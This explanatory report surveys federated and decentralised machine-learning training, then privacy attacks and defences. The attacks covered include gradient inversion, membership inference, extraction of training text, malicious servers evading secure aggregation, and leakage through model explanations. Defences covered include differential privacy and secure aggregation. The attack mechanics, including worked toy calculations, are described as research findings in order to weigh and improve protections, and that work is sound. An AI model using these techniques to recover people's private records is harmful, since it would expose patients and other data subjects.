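Training with only one step per round would need a very large number of rounds. Federated averaging reduces that number by letting clients take many steps before they send back their results. McMahan and colleagues found in their experiments that it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than training with one step per round.

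After many local training steps, the average of two good models may not be good. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 examples. The average of the two was much worse than either network when they had started from different random weights, but better than either when they had started from the same weights. This is why the server sends every client the same model at the start of a round.

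Federated learning can train models other than neural networks. *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications* notes that researchers have adapted it to logistic regression and tree-based models.

### Many phones or a few hospitals

McMahan and colleagues designed the method for phones. A phone's keyboard can learn to suggest words from what its owner types, and the owner supplies the correct answer by typing the next word. People also type passwords and private messages, which is a good reason not to collect the text. Google has since used federated learning to train word suggestions for its Gboard keyboard.

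A phone has little data and a slow connection, and its owner may switch it off. It typically takes part in training only when it is charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so the server draws a different group of phones each round. This can bias the model. For example, phones in Britain and America charge at different hours, so a round's training data may be mostly one kind of English.

A federation of hospitals may have only five or ten members, each with thousands of records and a permanent connection, and each able to take part in every round. Communication is less of a problem, but the members have to agree on what to predict and how to code each feature, and losing one hospital can remove a large share of the data.

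### When local data differ

The data held by each phone or hospital do not represent the whole population, which can bias federated averaging. Suppose the same two hospitals train a model that predicts a patient's days in hospital by multiplying the weight by a severity score. The small hospital takes serious cases, all with a severity of 3, and its patients stay six days on average, so its best weight is 2.0. The large hospital's patients all have a severity of 1 and stay one day on average, so its best weight is 1.0.

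If each hospital trains until its copy stops improving, it returns the same weight every time, whatever the server sent. The average is therefore 1.25 in every round. But the weight with the smallest squared error over all 400 patients is

(100 × 3² × 2.0 + 300 × 1² × 1.0) / (100 × 3² + 300 × 1²) = 2,100 / 1,200 = 1.75

The serious cases count for more because a change in the weight moves their predictions three times as far. Averaging by number of records does not account for this. With a weight of 1.25, the model predicts 3.75 days for patients who stay six. More rounds of the same length would not help. Shorter rounds would, because if each hospital took only one small step per round, the weight would approach 1.75, although this would take many more exchanges.

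Even 1.75 suits neither hospital, so another remedy is to let each hospital keep part of the model to itself. Manjah, Remacle and colleagues, in *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, tested this by predicting which patients would return within 30 days. They divided one hospital database among simulated hospitals, once very unevenly and once less so. On the very uneven split, models trained at single hospitals averaged 0.762, where 1 is a perfect score. Federated averaging scored 0.806, and a version with some layers specific to each hospital scored 0.831. On the less uneven split, the two federated methods scored 0.842 and 0.841. A model trained on the pooled data scored 0.86.

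### Federated, pooled and single-site accuracy

Diniz and colleagues collected 8,149 such comparisons from 160 health studies. About four-fifths of the decentralised models used federated learning. The table gives the share of comparisons in which one approach scored higher than the other. The Dice score measures how well a model's outline of, for example, a tumour overlaps with the correct outline. Specificity is the share of people without a condition whom the model correctly clears.

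| Measure | Pooled beats decentralised | Decentralised beats single-site |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 83% |
| Dice score | 78% | 72% |
| Specificity | 54% | 76% |
| AUC | 51% | 82% |

Decentralised models rank patients about as well as pooled ones, but more often put them on the wrong side of a threshold. Diniz and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, with scores that are systematically too high or too low. The AUC does not detect this problem. A hospital might recover some of the lost accuracy by resetting the threshold on its own patients.

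Models trained without pooling the data usually perform only slightly worse than those trained on pooled data. Where both models scored at least 0.80 and the pooled one was better, its median lead was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the measure. But in up to 18% of comparisons, only the pooled model reached 0.80. Pooling helped most with sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model finds, perhaps because averaging models from different hospitals dilutes what a single hospital has learned about a rare condition.

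The advantage over single-site models looks larger. In cases where a decentralised model reached 0.80 and a single-site model did not, the median gain was between 7.6 and 27 points. These figures exaggerate the usual benefit because they exclude all other cases.

The comparisons are also far from independent, since one study supplied about 1,300 of them. When Diniz and colleagues left out the studies with the most comparisons, the percentages generally changed by less than ten points. A change of that size could reverse the result for AUC but not the one for accuracy.

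Tahir and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from nine studies that predicted death, with 1.4 million patients. The combined AUC was 0.81 for federated models and 0.82 for models trained on pooled data, with almost identical confidence intervals. They rated four of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

In several of the nine, the federated model performed better than the pooled one, probably by chance or because the pooled model was trained less carefully. Keeping records apart can't add information, because anyone with the pooled records could run federated averaging on them.

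Federated training also takes longer. It took about nine times as long as central training in one study that Tahir and colleagues describe. That may be unusual, since Diniz and colleagues found that privacy-protecting techniques rarely doubled development time.

### Split, serverless and modular training

Split learning divides the network between a hospital and a server instead of copying it. The hospital runs its records through the first few layers and sends the resulting numbers to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, compares the predictions with the true outcomes, and sends back the gradients the hospital needs to adjust its own layers. In another version, the hospital also keeps the last layers, so the outcomes never leave it. Split learning suits a hospital with weak computers, but the two sides have to exchange numbers for every batch of records, not once per round.

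A model can also be trained without a central server. *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2021) describes a scheme in which each participant alternates between training on its own data and exchanging weights with its neighbours. Suppose four hospitals of equal size form a ring and have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, which average 1.25. In each exchange, every hospital replaces its weight with the average of its own and its two neighbours'. After two exchanges, one hospital has a weight of 1.33 and the others have 1.22. More exchanges would bring them closer to 1.25 but would require more communication. Swarm learning, which some hospitals have tried, also combines models directly between participants.

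*FlexOlmo* describes a modular approach for language models, in which data owners train separately and never need to be online together:

1. Every owner starts with the same public model.
2. Each owner copies some of its layers to make a module, called an expert, and trains only that copy on private text. The rest of the model stays frozen.
3. Each owner also trains a short list of numbers that represents the kind of text its expert suits.
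4. A developer joins the experts into one model. For each token, a component called the router compares the token with these lists and uses the best-matching experts.

The experts work together because each was trained to work with the same frozen model. On 31 tasks, the combined model scored on average 41% higher, in relative terms, than the public model, and 10.1% higher than models merged by earlier methods from separately trained ones. It also outperformed a model of the same general design trained with access to all the data and the same amount of computation. Shi and colleagues assembled the seven "private" collections themselves, from material such as news, Reddit posts and computer code, so the test did not involve seven real organisations.

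A data owner who wants to withdraw can have the expert trained on its data deleted, which removes that data's influence without retraining the rest of the model. Federated averaging has no equivalent, because nobody can subtract one hospital's contribution from the finished weights without a record of every round. To remove only one person's text, the owner would have to retrain its expert, because deleting the expert would remove the influence of the whole collection.

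### How often hospitals really do this

Most of the health research on federated learning took place on data that somebody had already gathered. Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, cite a review of 612 articles published up to August 2023, in which only 5.2%, or about 32, involved real clinical application. They propose that every paper state its level on a six-point scale:

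| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | One institution trains a model on its own data |
| 1 | Researchers split one dataset into pretend sites |
| 2 | Researchers gather data from several sites, then separate them again |
| 3 | Institutions keep their data and share only updates, with much manual work |
| 4 | As in level 3, but with standard data formats and more automation |
| 5 | Models train continuously inside live clinical systems |

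Real federation begins at level 3. Santos and Keane say levels 2 and 3 differ mostly in governance and networks, not algorithms. Hospitals still need formal agreements even though no records move, and they also need on-site computing power and secure connections through their firewalls.

Other reviews give different shares, partly because they count different things. In *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, six of 68 studies (8.8%) trained across real institutions, while half divided a dataset artificially. In *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, nine of 22 studies (40.9%) used real data from several sites. That figure does not show how many reached level 3, since researchers can pool data from several hospitals before using them. Only six of the 22 tested their model on a site left out of training or on other external data.

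The accuracy figures therefore come mainly from simulations. Artificially split data may be easier or harder to learn from than data held by real hospitals, and simulations leave out the firewalls, incompatible records and staff shortages that can stop a project.

In 2026, seven hospitals are testing the DataTools4Heart platform with real clinical data, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*. ICT&health's *Canada builds national health data network for AI* reports that Canada is backing 14 federated health-data projects with 55 partners. These tests and investments don't yet show that federated models improve care.

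### Training large models across sites

Federated learning has had little use in training language models, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the overhead of synchronising participants and to worse performance. Interest in spreading out the training of large models comes mostly from the difficulty of gathering computing hardware, rather than data, in one place. *Agora* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind ordinary large-scale training: very fast links between chips, identical chips, and one owner who keeps them running.

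Slow connections are the main obstacle to training a model over the internet. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years if the computers exchanged updates after every step.

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces traffic the way federated averaging does, by having each site train alone for up to 500 steps before an exchange. This cuts communication 500-fold with a small loss of performance. The loss grows with the number of sites. Using eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one.

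In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters this way, and they describe the run as the largest of its kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. In each round, participants trained for about 20 minutes, compressed their updates more than 146-fold, and spent about 70 seconds exchanging them. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and an average of 17 contributed to each round.

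Covenant-72B was competitive with two models of similar size that Meta and the LLM360 project had trained in ordinary data centres. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's model and 65.5% for LLM360's. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% and 82.9%. The other two models are old, however, and Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs completed over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used for the leading models, although the scale of these runs was growing about 20-fold a year.

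Participants in Covenant-72B downloaded portions of a prepared collection, mostly public web text, and trained on what the organisers assigned them, so it is also not an example of learning from private data.

Large companies can instead spread a training run across their own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo developed for this at Google. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a model with 12 billion parameters, trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, matched the quality of one trained at a single site. If one region fails, the others can continue. Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, considers a run across a dozen distant sites feasible but expects developers to build larger single sites first.

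### Who controls decentralised training?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that train across several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet without a central point of control. Google belongs to the first group, so it still controls everything when it spreads the work among its four regions.

In federated averaging, the data holders are independent, but whoever runs the server usually chooses the model, what it predicts, who may join and how much each update counts. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that the data holders still have to trust the server. Their updates can also leak information about their records. If one hospital has 300 records and another has 100, averaging by number of records gives the larger hospital three-quarters of the influence, even if the model then works badly for the smaller hospital's patients.

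The organisers of a federation have to ask a hospital again before training a model on its records for a new purpose, and the hospital can refuse. It would lose this important power by handing over its records. The hospital has much less power over the existing model. Even with FlexOlmo, an owner who withdraws depends on whoever runs the combined model to delete the expert, and cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded.

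Training without a central server still requires coordination. Covenant-72B was open to anyone in principle, but each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few individuals can afford. A program called a validator scored the participants' updates and chose which to include in each round. This protects the model from careless or malicious participants, but it also gives whoever sets the scoring rules influence over what the model learns.

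The run relied on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing computing power. In April 2026, a month after Lidin and colleagues described the model, their company left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the company's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of it and suspending payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves responded publicly but did not address the accusations. Dare was a party to the dispute, so his account needs independent confirmation. Still, a network with many contributors can depend on a few people who manage its payments and software.

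Hospitals can deal with some of this in the agreements they already have to sign. An agreement could give members a joint say over the model's purpose, require separate results for each hospital's patients, and guarantee every member a copy of the finished model.

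## Does keeping data local keep it private?

In federated learning, a hospital's records never leave its computers, so someone who breaks into the central server won't find them. But the server receives updates calculated from those records, and the records also shape the finished model. How much an outsider can learn from either depends on the model, the number of records behind each update, and what the outsider can see or change.

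### What an update can reveal

Suppose a hospital trains a linear model on a single patient and sends the server the changes in its weights. The change in each feature's weight is proportional to the patient's value for that feature. If the weight for age changes by 0.70, the weight for blood pressure by 1.40 and the intercept by 0.01, the server can divide the first two changes by the third to find that the patient is 70 years old and has a blood pressure of 140. With 100 patients, the update is a sum of 100 such contributions, and many different groups of patients could have produced the same sum.

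Researchers disagree about how often an attacker could recover records from real updates. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested such attacks on images under conditions that favoured the attacker. Each update came from one photograph, and the attacker knew its label. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern image classifiers (Swin-T), and when a second photograph was added to the update, the result was almost entirely noise. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of such attacks, also concluded that they pose a limited threat to practical systems.

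However, Valadi and colleagues tested only one photograph per setting and excluded attackers who have already trained a model on similar images. They also warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they could recover pictures from.

In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) reconstructed training data from the raw result of one training step, without tampering with the model. They recovered 94 to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128, and all the records in a tabular batch of 64. Their network had only two layers and random starting weights, and the attack does not cover federated averaging with many local steps per round. Still, a small network that a hospital trains on tabular data is in some ways closer to the one they attacked than to a modern image classifier.

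Updates to language models can also reveal text. *MineGrad* (2026) reports almost perfect reconstruction, although longer passages were harder to recover. The clients sent fewer numbers because they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but this did not protect them. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) finds that recovery is harder when an update mixes more text together, but the attacker could still expose more sentences by removing the contribution of those already recovered.

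A dishonest server can also alter the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes such an attack, which perfectly reconstructed batches of up to 4,096 records and works on both images and tabular data. Clients may be able to detect these alterations. *Hear No Evil* (2025) presents a program that checks the model's parameters for suspicious changes before training begins, and argues that such checks remove any serious threat to practical systems. That argument assumes the checks will also detect new kinds of attack.

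### What a finished model can reveal

Hiding the updates would not be enough to keep the data private, because an attacker can also study the finished model. A model trained on pooled data carries the same kind of risk.

Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, membership reveals a diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to predict their training cases slightly better than new ones. Some cases are easy for any model to predict, so the strongest attacks compare the model with reference models, some trained with the record and some without it. Suppose the model's loss on a record is 2.1. If the reference models average a loss of 2.0 when trained with the record and 2.6 when trained without it, the record was probably in the model's training data.

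In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to test membership inference attacks on language models with up to a billion parameters. When a model was trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. Repetition made the attack more successful. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained it twice on half the text instead of once on all of it.

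Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model using a smaller dataset, is riskier because it often uses each record several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's word probabilities with those of the original model. On GPT-2, this method detected 82.6% of the news passages in the fine-tuning data while wrongly flagging 1% of other passages. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, it detected only 1.5%.

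However, LoRA does not guarantee privacy. On the larger Llama-2, the same attack still detected 17.6% of passages. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked LoRA using a reference model trained on similar data, and achieved AUCs of 0.86 and 1.00 on two datasets unlike the original training data.

Even a strong attack can wrongly flag many passages when few of the candidates were in the fine-tuning data. Suppose 10,000 of a million passages were. If an attacker detects 82.6% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, they flag 8,260 passages correctly and 9,900 wrongly. At a stricter threshold, Ilić and colleagues detected 33.1% of the passages that were in the data, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At those rates, the attacker would flag 3,310 correctly and 990 wrongly, so a flagged passage would have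 a 77% chance of having been in the data.

Language models can also repeat training text word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, 2026) reports recovering long passages of copyrighted books from commercial models, including about 77% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that text is easier to extract when it is repeated in the training data and when the model is larger. A medical note that appears once is therefore less likely to be extracted than a famous book, which appears on the web many times.

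But an auditor who fails to extract the note has not shown that it wasn't in the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that models don't memorise all their training data, and that no single procedure extracts everything they do memorise. A test for extraction also can't replace a test for membership inference, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two.

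### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server calculate the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any one of them. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts:

| Hospital | True update | Secret numbers | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50, +20 | 74 |
| B | 1 | −50, +30 | −19 |
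| C | 7 | −20, −30 | −43 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The secret numbers cancel, so the model loses no accuracy. Real protocols use far larger random numbers and can still work if hospitals drop out midway.

The server and the participants still learn the total. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) stresses that hiding the messages does not limit what the released result reveals about a patient. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes the same problem among pharmaceutical companies. One company could discover that a company in the group had trained on a particular example, but not which company. If a company joined or left during training, a change in the result could identify that company.

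A server can sometimes get round secure aggregation. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious server could do this by sending different models to different clients, however many took part. Clients can guard against this attack by checking that they all received the same model. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a server that follows the rules but combines the totals from many rounds to infer facts about individual clients.

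With only two hospitals, secure aggregation can't hide either one's update from the other, since each can subtract its own update from the total. Two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, planned to train a federated model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. *English Summary* (2023), from Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, which reviewed the plan, states that each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data. It also states that combining the results would disclose personal data, because either provider could use methods such as membership inference to obtain some of the other's data, even if this would be cumbersome.

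Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended as a result. They add that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that the specific risks are assessed.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a release can reveal about any one record, whatever the attacker knows or does. It requires some randomness in the calculation, so that the same data can produce different results. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) gives the standard definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results. A randomised method M is differentially private if

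Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceeding that limit. At ε = 1, the probability changes by a factor of at most about 2.7, ignoring δ. If a result has a 10% chance without a patient's record, it has at most about a 27% chance with it. The maximum factor is about 7.4 at ε = 2 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

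The same formula limits membership inference. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can correctly flag at most 2.7% of members at ε = 1 and 7.4% at ε = 2. At ε = 8, the formula imposes almost no limit.

A model trained with differential privacy can still learn general patterns. If the data show that smokers often develop lung cancer, an insurer can use this against a smoker whose record was never in the data. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has five records and each is protected at ε = 1, the limit for the patient is ε = 5, which means that including all five records can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 148.

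A company can call a product differentially private while promising very little privacy. In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published final guidelines to help organisations judge such claims. A hospital should ask what ε and δ are, and whether they apply to a patient, a visit or a single line of text.

### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which changes each training step:

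1. Calculate a separate gradient for each record, which gives the direction and size of the change that record would make to the model.
2. Clip the gradients, by shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C. No record can then have more than a fixed influence.
3. Add the gradients together, and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Divide by the number of records and update the model.
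5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, which determines the final ε.

Suppose a model has one weight, a clipping limit of 1, and five records with gradients of 0.2, −0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 6.0. Clipping reduces the 6.0 to 1, so the sum falls from 6.6 to 1.6 and the average is 0.32. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the sum typically shifts this average by about 0.2, more than half its value. With 500 records, the same noise would shift the average by only about 0.002, so private training works best with very large batches.

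In a federation, the server can add the noise if the clients trust it. Otherwise, each client can add enough to protect its own update, but with 100 clients, the total then has ten times as much noise as necessary. If secure aggregation hides the individual updates, each client needs to add only a tenth as much. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* calls this approach distributed differential privacy. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) reports that combining the two methods gave a significantly better trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

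### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest model with downloadable weights trained this way. Its training had an ε of at most 2 and used about 518,000 sequences of text per step on average. Its designers chose these settings by building on work by McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), who worked out how computation, privacy and performance trade off in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*.

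The table compares VaultGemma with a recent Google model of the same size and with the largest version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Sensible endings (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training methods.

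Google detected no memorised text when it prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training passages, but it found some in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy. The formal guarantee covers only individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people or whole documents. The training data could include the same document up to seven times. For a sequence that appears seven times, the general limit is ε = 14, which allows its presence to change the probability of a given output by a factor of more than a million.

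### Private fine-tuning and false statements

Developers more often apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which takes less computation but leaves the original training data unprotected. Marek and colleagues tested this approach with membership inference attacks. Without differential privacy, their strongest attack had an average AUC close to 1. At ε = 8, its average AUC was 0.73 for fine-tuning data unlike the original training data and 0.78 for similar data. The noise therefore gave more protection against this attack than the formula guarantees at ε = 8, although a better attack might succeed more often.

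Private training can also make a model less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles created after its original training. They then asked it to write articles on the same topics, and an automated checker measured the share of statements that the real articles supported:

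| Model | Articles about AI | Articles about science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, fine-tuning at ε = 8 brought no measurable gain in accuracy over the original model. Differential privacy is partly meant to have this effect, since a fact that appears in one record should have little influence. But the models made false statements instead of leaving out the facts they had failed to learn. Human raters also found more unsupported statements from the model trained at ε = 16 than from the one trained without privacy. In a hospital, such a model might protect the privacy of the only patient with a rare drug reaction but give a doctor wrong information about the drug.

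### The cost to small groups

Noise added for privacy can hide what a model learns from a small group. Suppose a batch contains 95 patients from a majority group and 5 from a minority, and each patient can change the model by at most 1 unit. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 units is small compared with the majority's maximum combined effect of 95, but it is twice the minority's maximum of 5.

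Clipping can make this worse because it shrinks large gradients most, and a model tends to produce large gradients for members of groups it predicts badly. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses this mathematically and traces the unequal loss of accuracy to clipping, the groups' shares of the data, and differences in the strength of their features.

Better engineering can reduce the harm. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites research suggesting that the disparity arises mainly when developers reuse settings from ordinary training without adjusting them. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the clipping limit during training but never lets it fall below a chosen minimum. The method improved accuracy for the group of cases that the model predicted worst. A hospital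 should still measure accuracy separately for each patient group.

### Trusted hardware and synthetic data

Trusted hardware is a protected area of a chip that hides data even from the computer's operator and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. It can combine clients' updates without showing them to the server's owner, and clients can check the program before sending anything. But they have to trust the chip's maker, and the hardware doesn't limit what the finished model reveals. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones, so a hospital can share them for many purposes. They carry the same risk as any other model output, because the program that generates them may have memorised real patients' records. Generating them with differential privacy limits this risk, but again has drawbacks. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that modelling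 each group separately usually made synthetic data fairer, but under strong privacy protection it put the minority at a disadvantage when the groups differed in size.

### Which combination answers which threat?

| Threat | Useful protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A thief breaks into the central server | Local storage | Updates and models on the server |
| The server's owner reads individual updates | Secure aggregation with many clients, or trusted hardware | The total and the finished model |
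| The server tampers with the model | Checks by clients, plus noise added before anything is sent | Whatever the chosen ε allows |
| Another participant studies the shared model | Differential privacy for each patient | General patterns, and whatever ε allows |
| An outsider queries the finished model or reads its explanations | Differential privacy for each patient | General patterns, and whatever ε allows |
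| A thief breaks into the hospital | Ordinary computer security | All the hospital's records, if this fails |

Secure aggregation and differential privacy work well together in a large federation of phones, because each update is hidden among many others and the noise is small compared with the sum of the updates.

Secure aggregation could not hide the two Swedish providers' updates from each other, so they would have needed differential privacy for a mathematical guarantee. With patients from only two providers, however, the added noise might have cancelled much of the accuracy they hoped to gain by working together. Inviting more hospitals would have helped with both problems. The providers could also have agreed by contract not to attack each other's data and restricted who could use the model. These measures would have made misuse less likely, but would not have limited what a participant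 who broke the agreement could learn.

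## Can a model be both private and interpretable?

Explanations reveal extra information about a model, and the noise that differential privacy adds to protect records can distort the patterns people want to interpret. Whether privacy and interpretability conflict in practice depends on the kind of explanation and where the noise is added.

### Membership inference from explanations

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an explanation can reveal that a record was in the training data. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary, where its answer switches, away from the training records. Small changes to those records then have little effect on the model's output, so their gradients are small. Their attack calculates how much an explanation's values vary across features and labels records with low variance as training data.

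Half of the records tested came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, the attack beat guessing on shopping histories (the Purchase data) and Texas hospital stays. It failed on census incomes (Adult) and on the records of diabetic patients. Overfitting probably explains the difference. The Texas model classified 98% of its training cases correctly but only 52% of new ones, whereas the Adult model scored 85% on both. The explanations added nothing for an attacker who already knew the model's loss on the record, so they help an attacker most when a service returns only a decision and an explanation.

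Attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. But LIME is slow, so Shokri and colleagues tested it on models with only 1,000 training records, and at that size even the gradient attack failed on Purchase. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, have since shown that LIME does leak. They use its linear model to estimate how far a record is from the decision boundary:

distance = |LIME's prediction − 0.5| / length of LIME's list of weights

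If LIME's prediction is 0.9 and its two weights are 0.3 and 0.4, the list of weights has length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and the distance is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. For a counterfactual, the attacker measures its distance from the original record. The attacker needs only about 30 records of known membership to set a threshold, and then one query per target. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

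| Data | Features | LIME | Best of three counterfactual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 600 | 85% | 95% |
| Texas | 6,170 | 64% | 82% |
| Location | 446 | 71% | 80% |
| Adult | 14 | about 50% | 51% |

Attackers could achieve some of this success without explanations. Shokri and colleagues' Purchase model was right about every training case and 75% of new ones. An attacker who knew the true answers and guessed "member" whenever the model was right would succeed 62.5% of the time without an explanation. In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, a survey of 25 studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue that the fair comparison is with the same attacker without the explanation, a comparison many studies omit.

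Some explanations reveal training records directly. One method explains a prediction by showing the training cases that most influenced it, and Shokri and colleagues found that an attacker could use these explanations to recover almost all of a dataset with many features. Unusual records have more influence, so members of minorities were at particular risk. Interpretable models that compare a new case with past ones, as ModernNCA does with similar customers, have the same problem if they show users real records.

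### Explanations of privately trained models

Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, compared attacks with and without counterfactuals. On brainwave recordings, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. When the researchers trained the model with differential privacy at ε = 3, counterfactuals raised it from 27% to 79%. (An accuracy of 27% would be worse than guessing on a balanced test, so the size of that rise is hard to interpret.)

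This is consistent with the guarantee, because Ezzeddine and colleagues' counterfactual program also used the original training data, which the guarantee did not cover. An explanation computed only from a differentially private model cannot reveal more about the training records than the guarantee allows, because anyone with the model could have calculated it. A hospital that wants to explain a private model therefore has to check what other data the explanation program uses. For example, the "typical patients" that SHAP uses to fill in absent features can be real records.

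### Copying a model or a person's data

Explanations can also help someone copy a model. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so one gradient reveals them all. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Oksuz and colleagues report that 10 gradients were enough to train a copy with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary predictions. Counterfactuals show where decisions change. Attackers used about 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with a model trained on the Adult data 93% of the time, and other researchers used counterfactuals to recover decision trees exactly. LIME and SHAP helped attackers choose which cases to query next, but pixel-level explanations of images contained too little information to help.

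Copying a model mainly harms its owner, and hospitals that publish a readable model have already accepted that others can copy it. But an attacker can also use a copy to plan attacks on the training records without querying the original model any further.

Another attack targets the person who receives the explanation. Suppose a linear model adds 0.5 points of risk per year of age, and the average patient is 40. If a patient's report gives age a SHAP value of +10, anyone who sees the report and knows the model can work out that she is 40 + 10/0.5 = 60. For more complicated models, the attacker has to estimate the patient's data, as researchers did with explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Private training doesn't prevent this attack, because it works even if the patient's record was never in the training data. The hospital has to store and share the report as carefully as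 the record.

### What noise does to explanations

Adding noise during training changes the model and therefore its explanations. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) found that explanations of private models were largely uncorrelated with those of ordinary models. The private models' explanations could still be faithful, since a private model may rely on different features from an ordinary one. But a doctor trying to learn which signs predict an illness would get a different answer from a private model than from an ordinary one.

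The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure importance. In *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026), a measure based on the splits in tree models showed noise changing the order of the most important features and spreading importance more evenly among them. SHAP values showed some changes among the leading features but otherwise stayed largely consistent, even at ε = 0.01.

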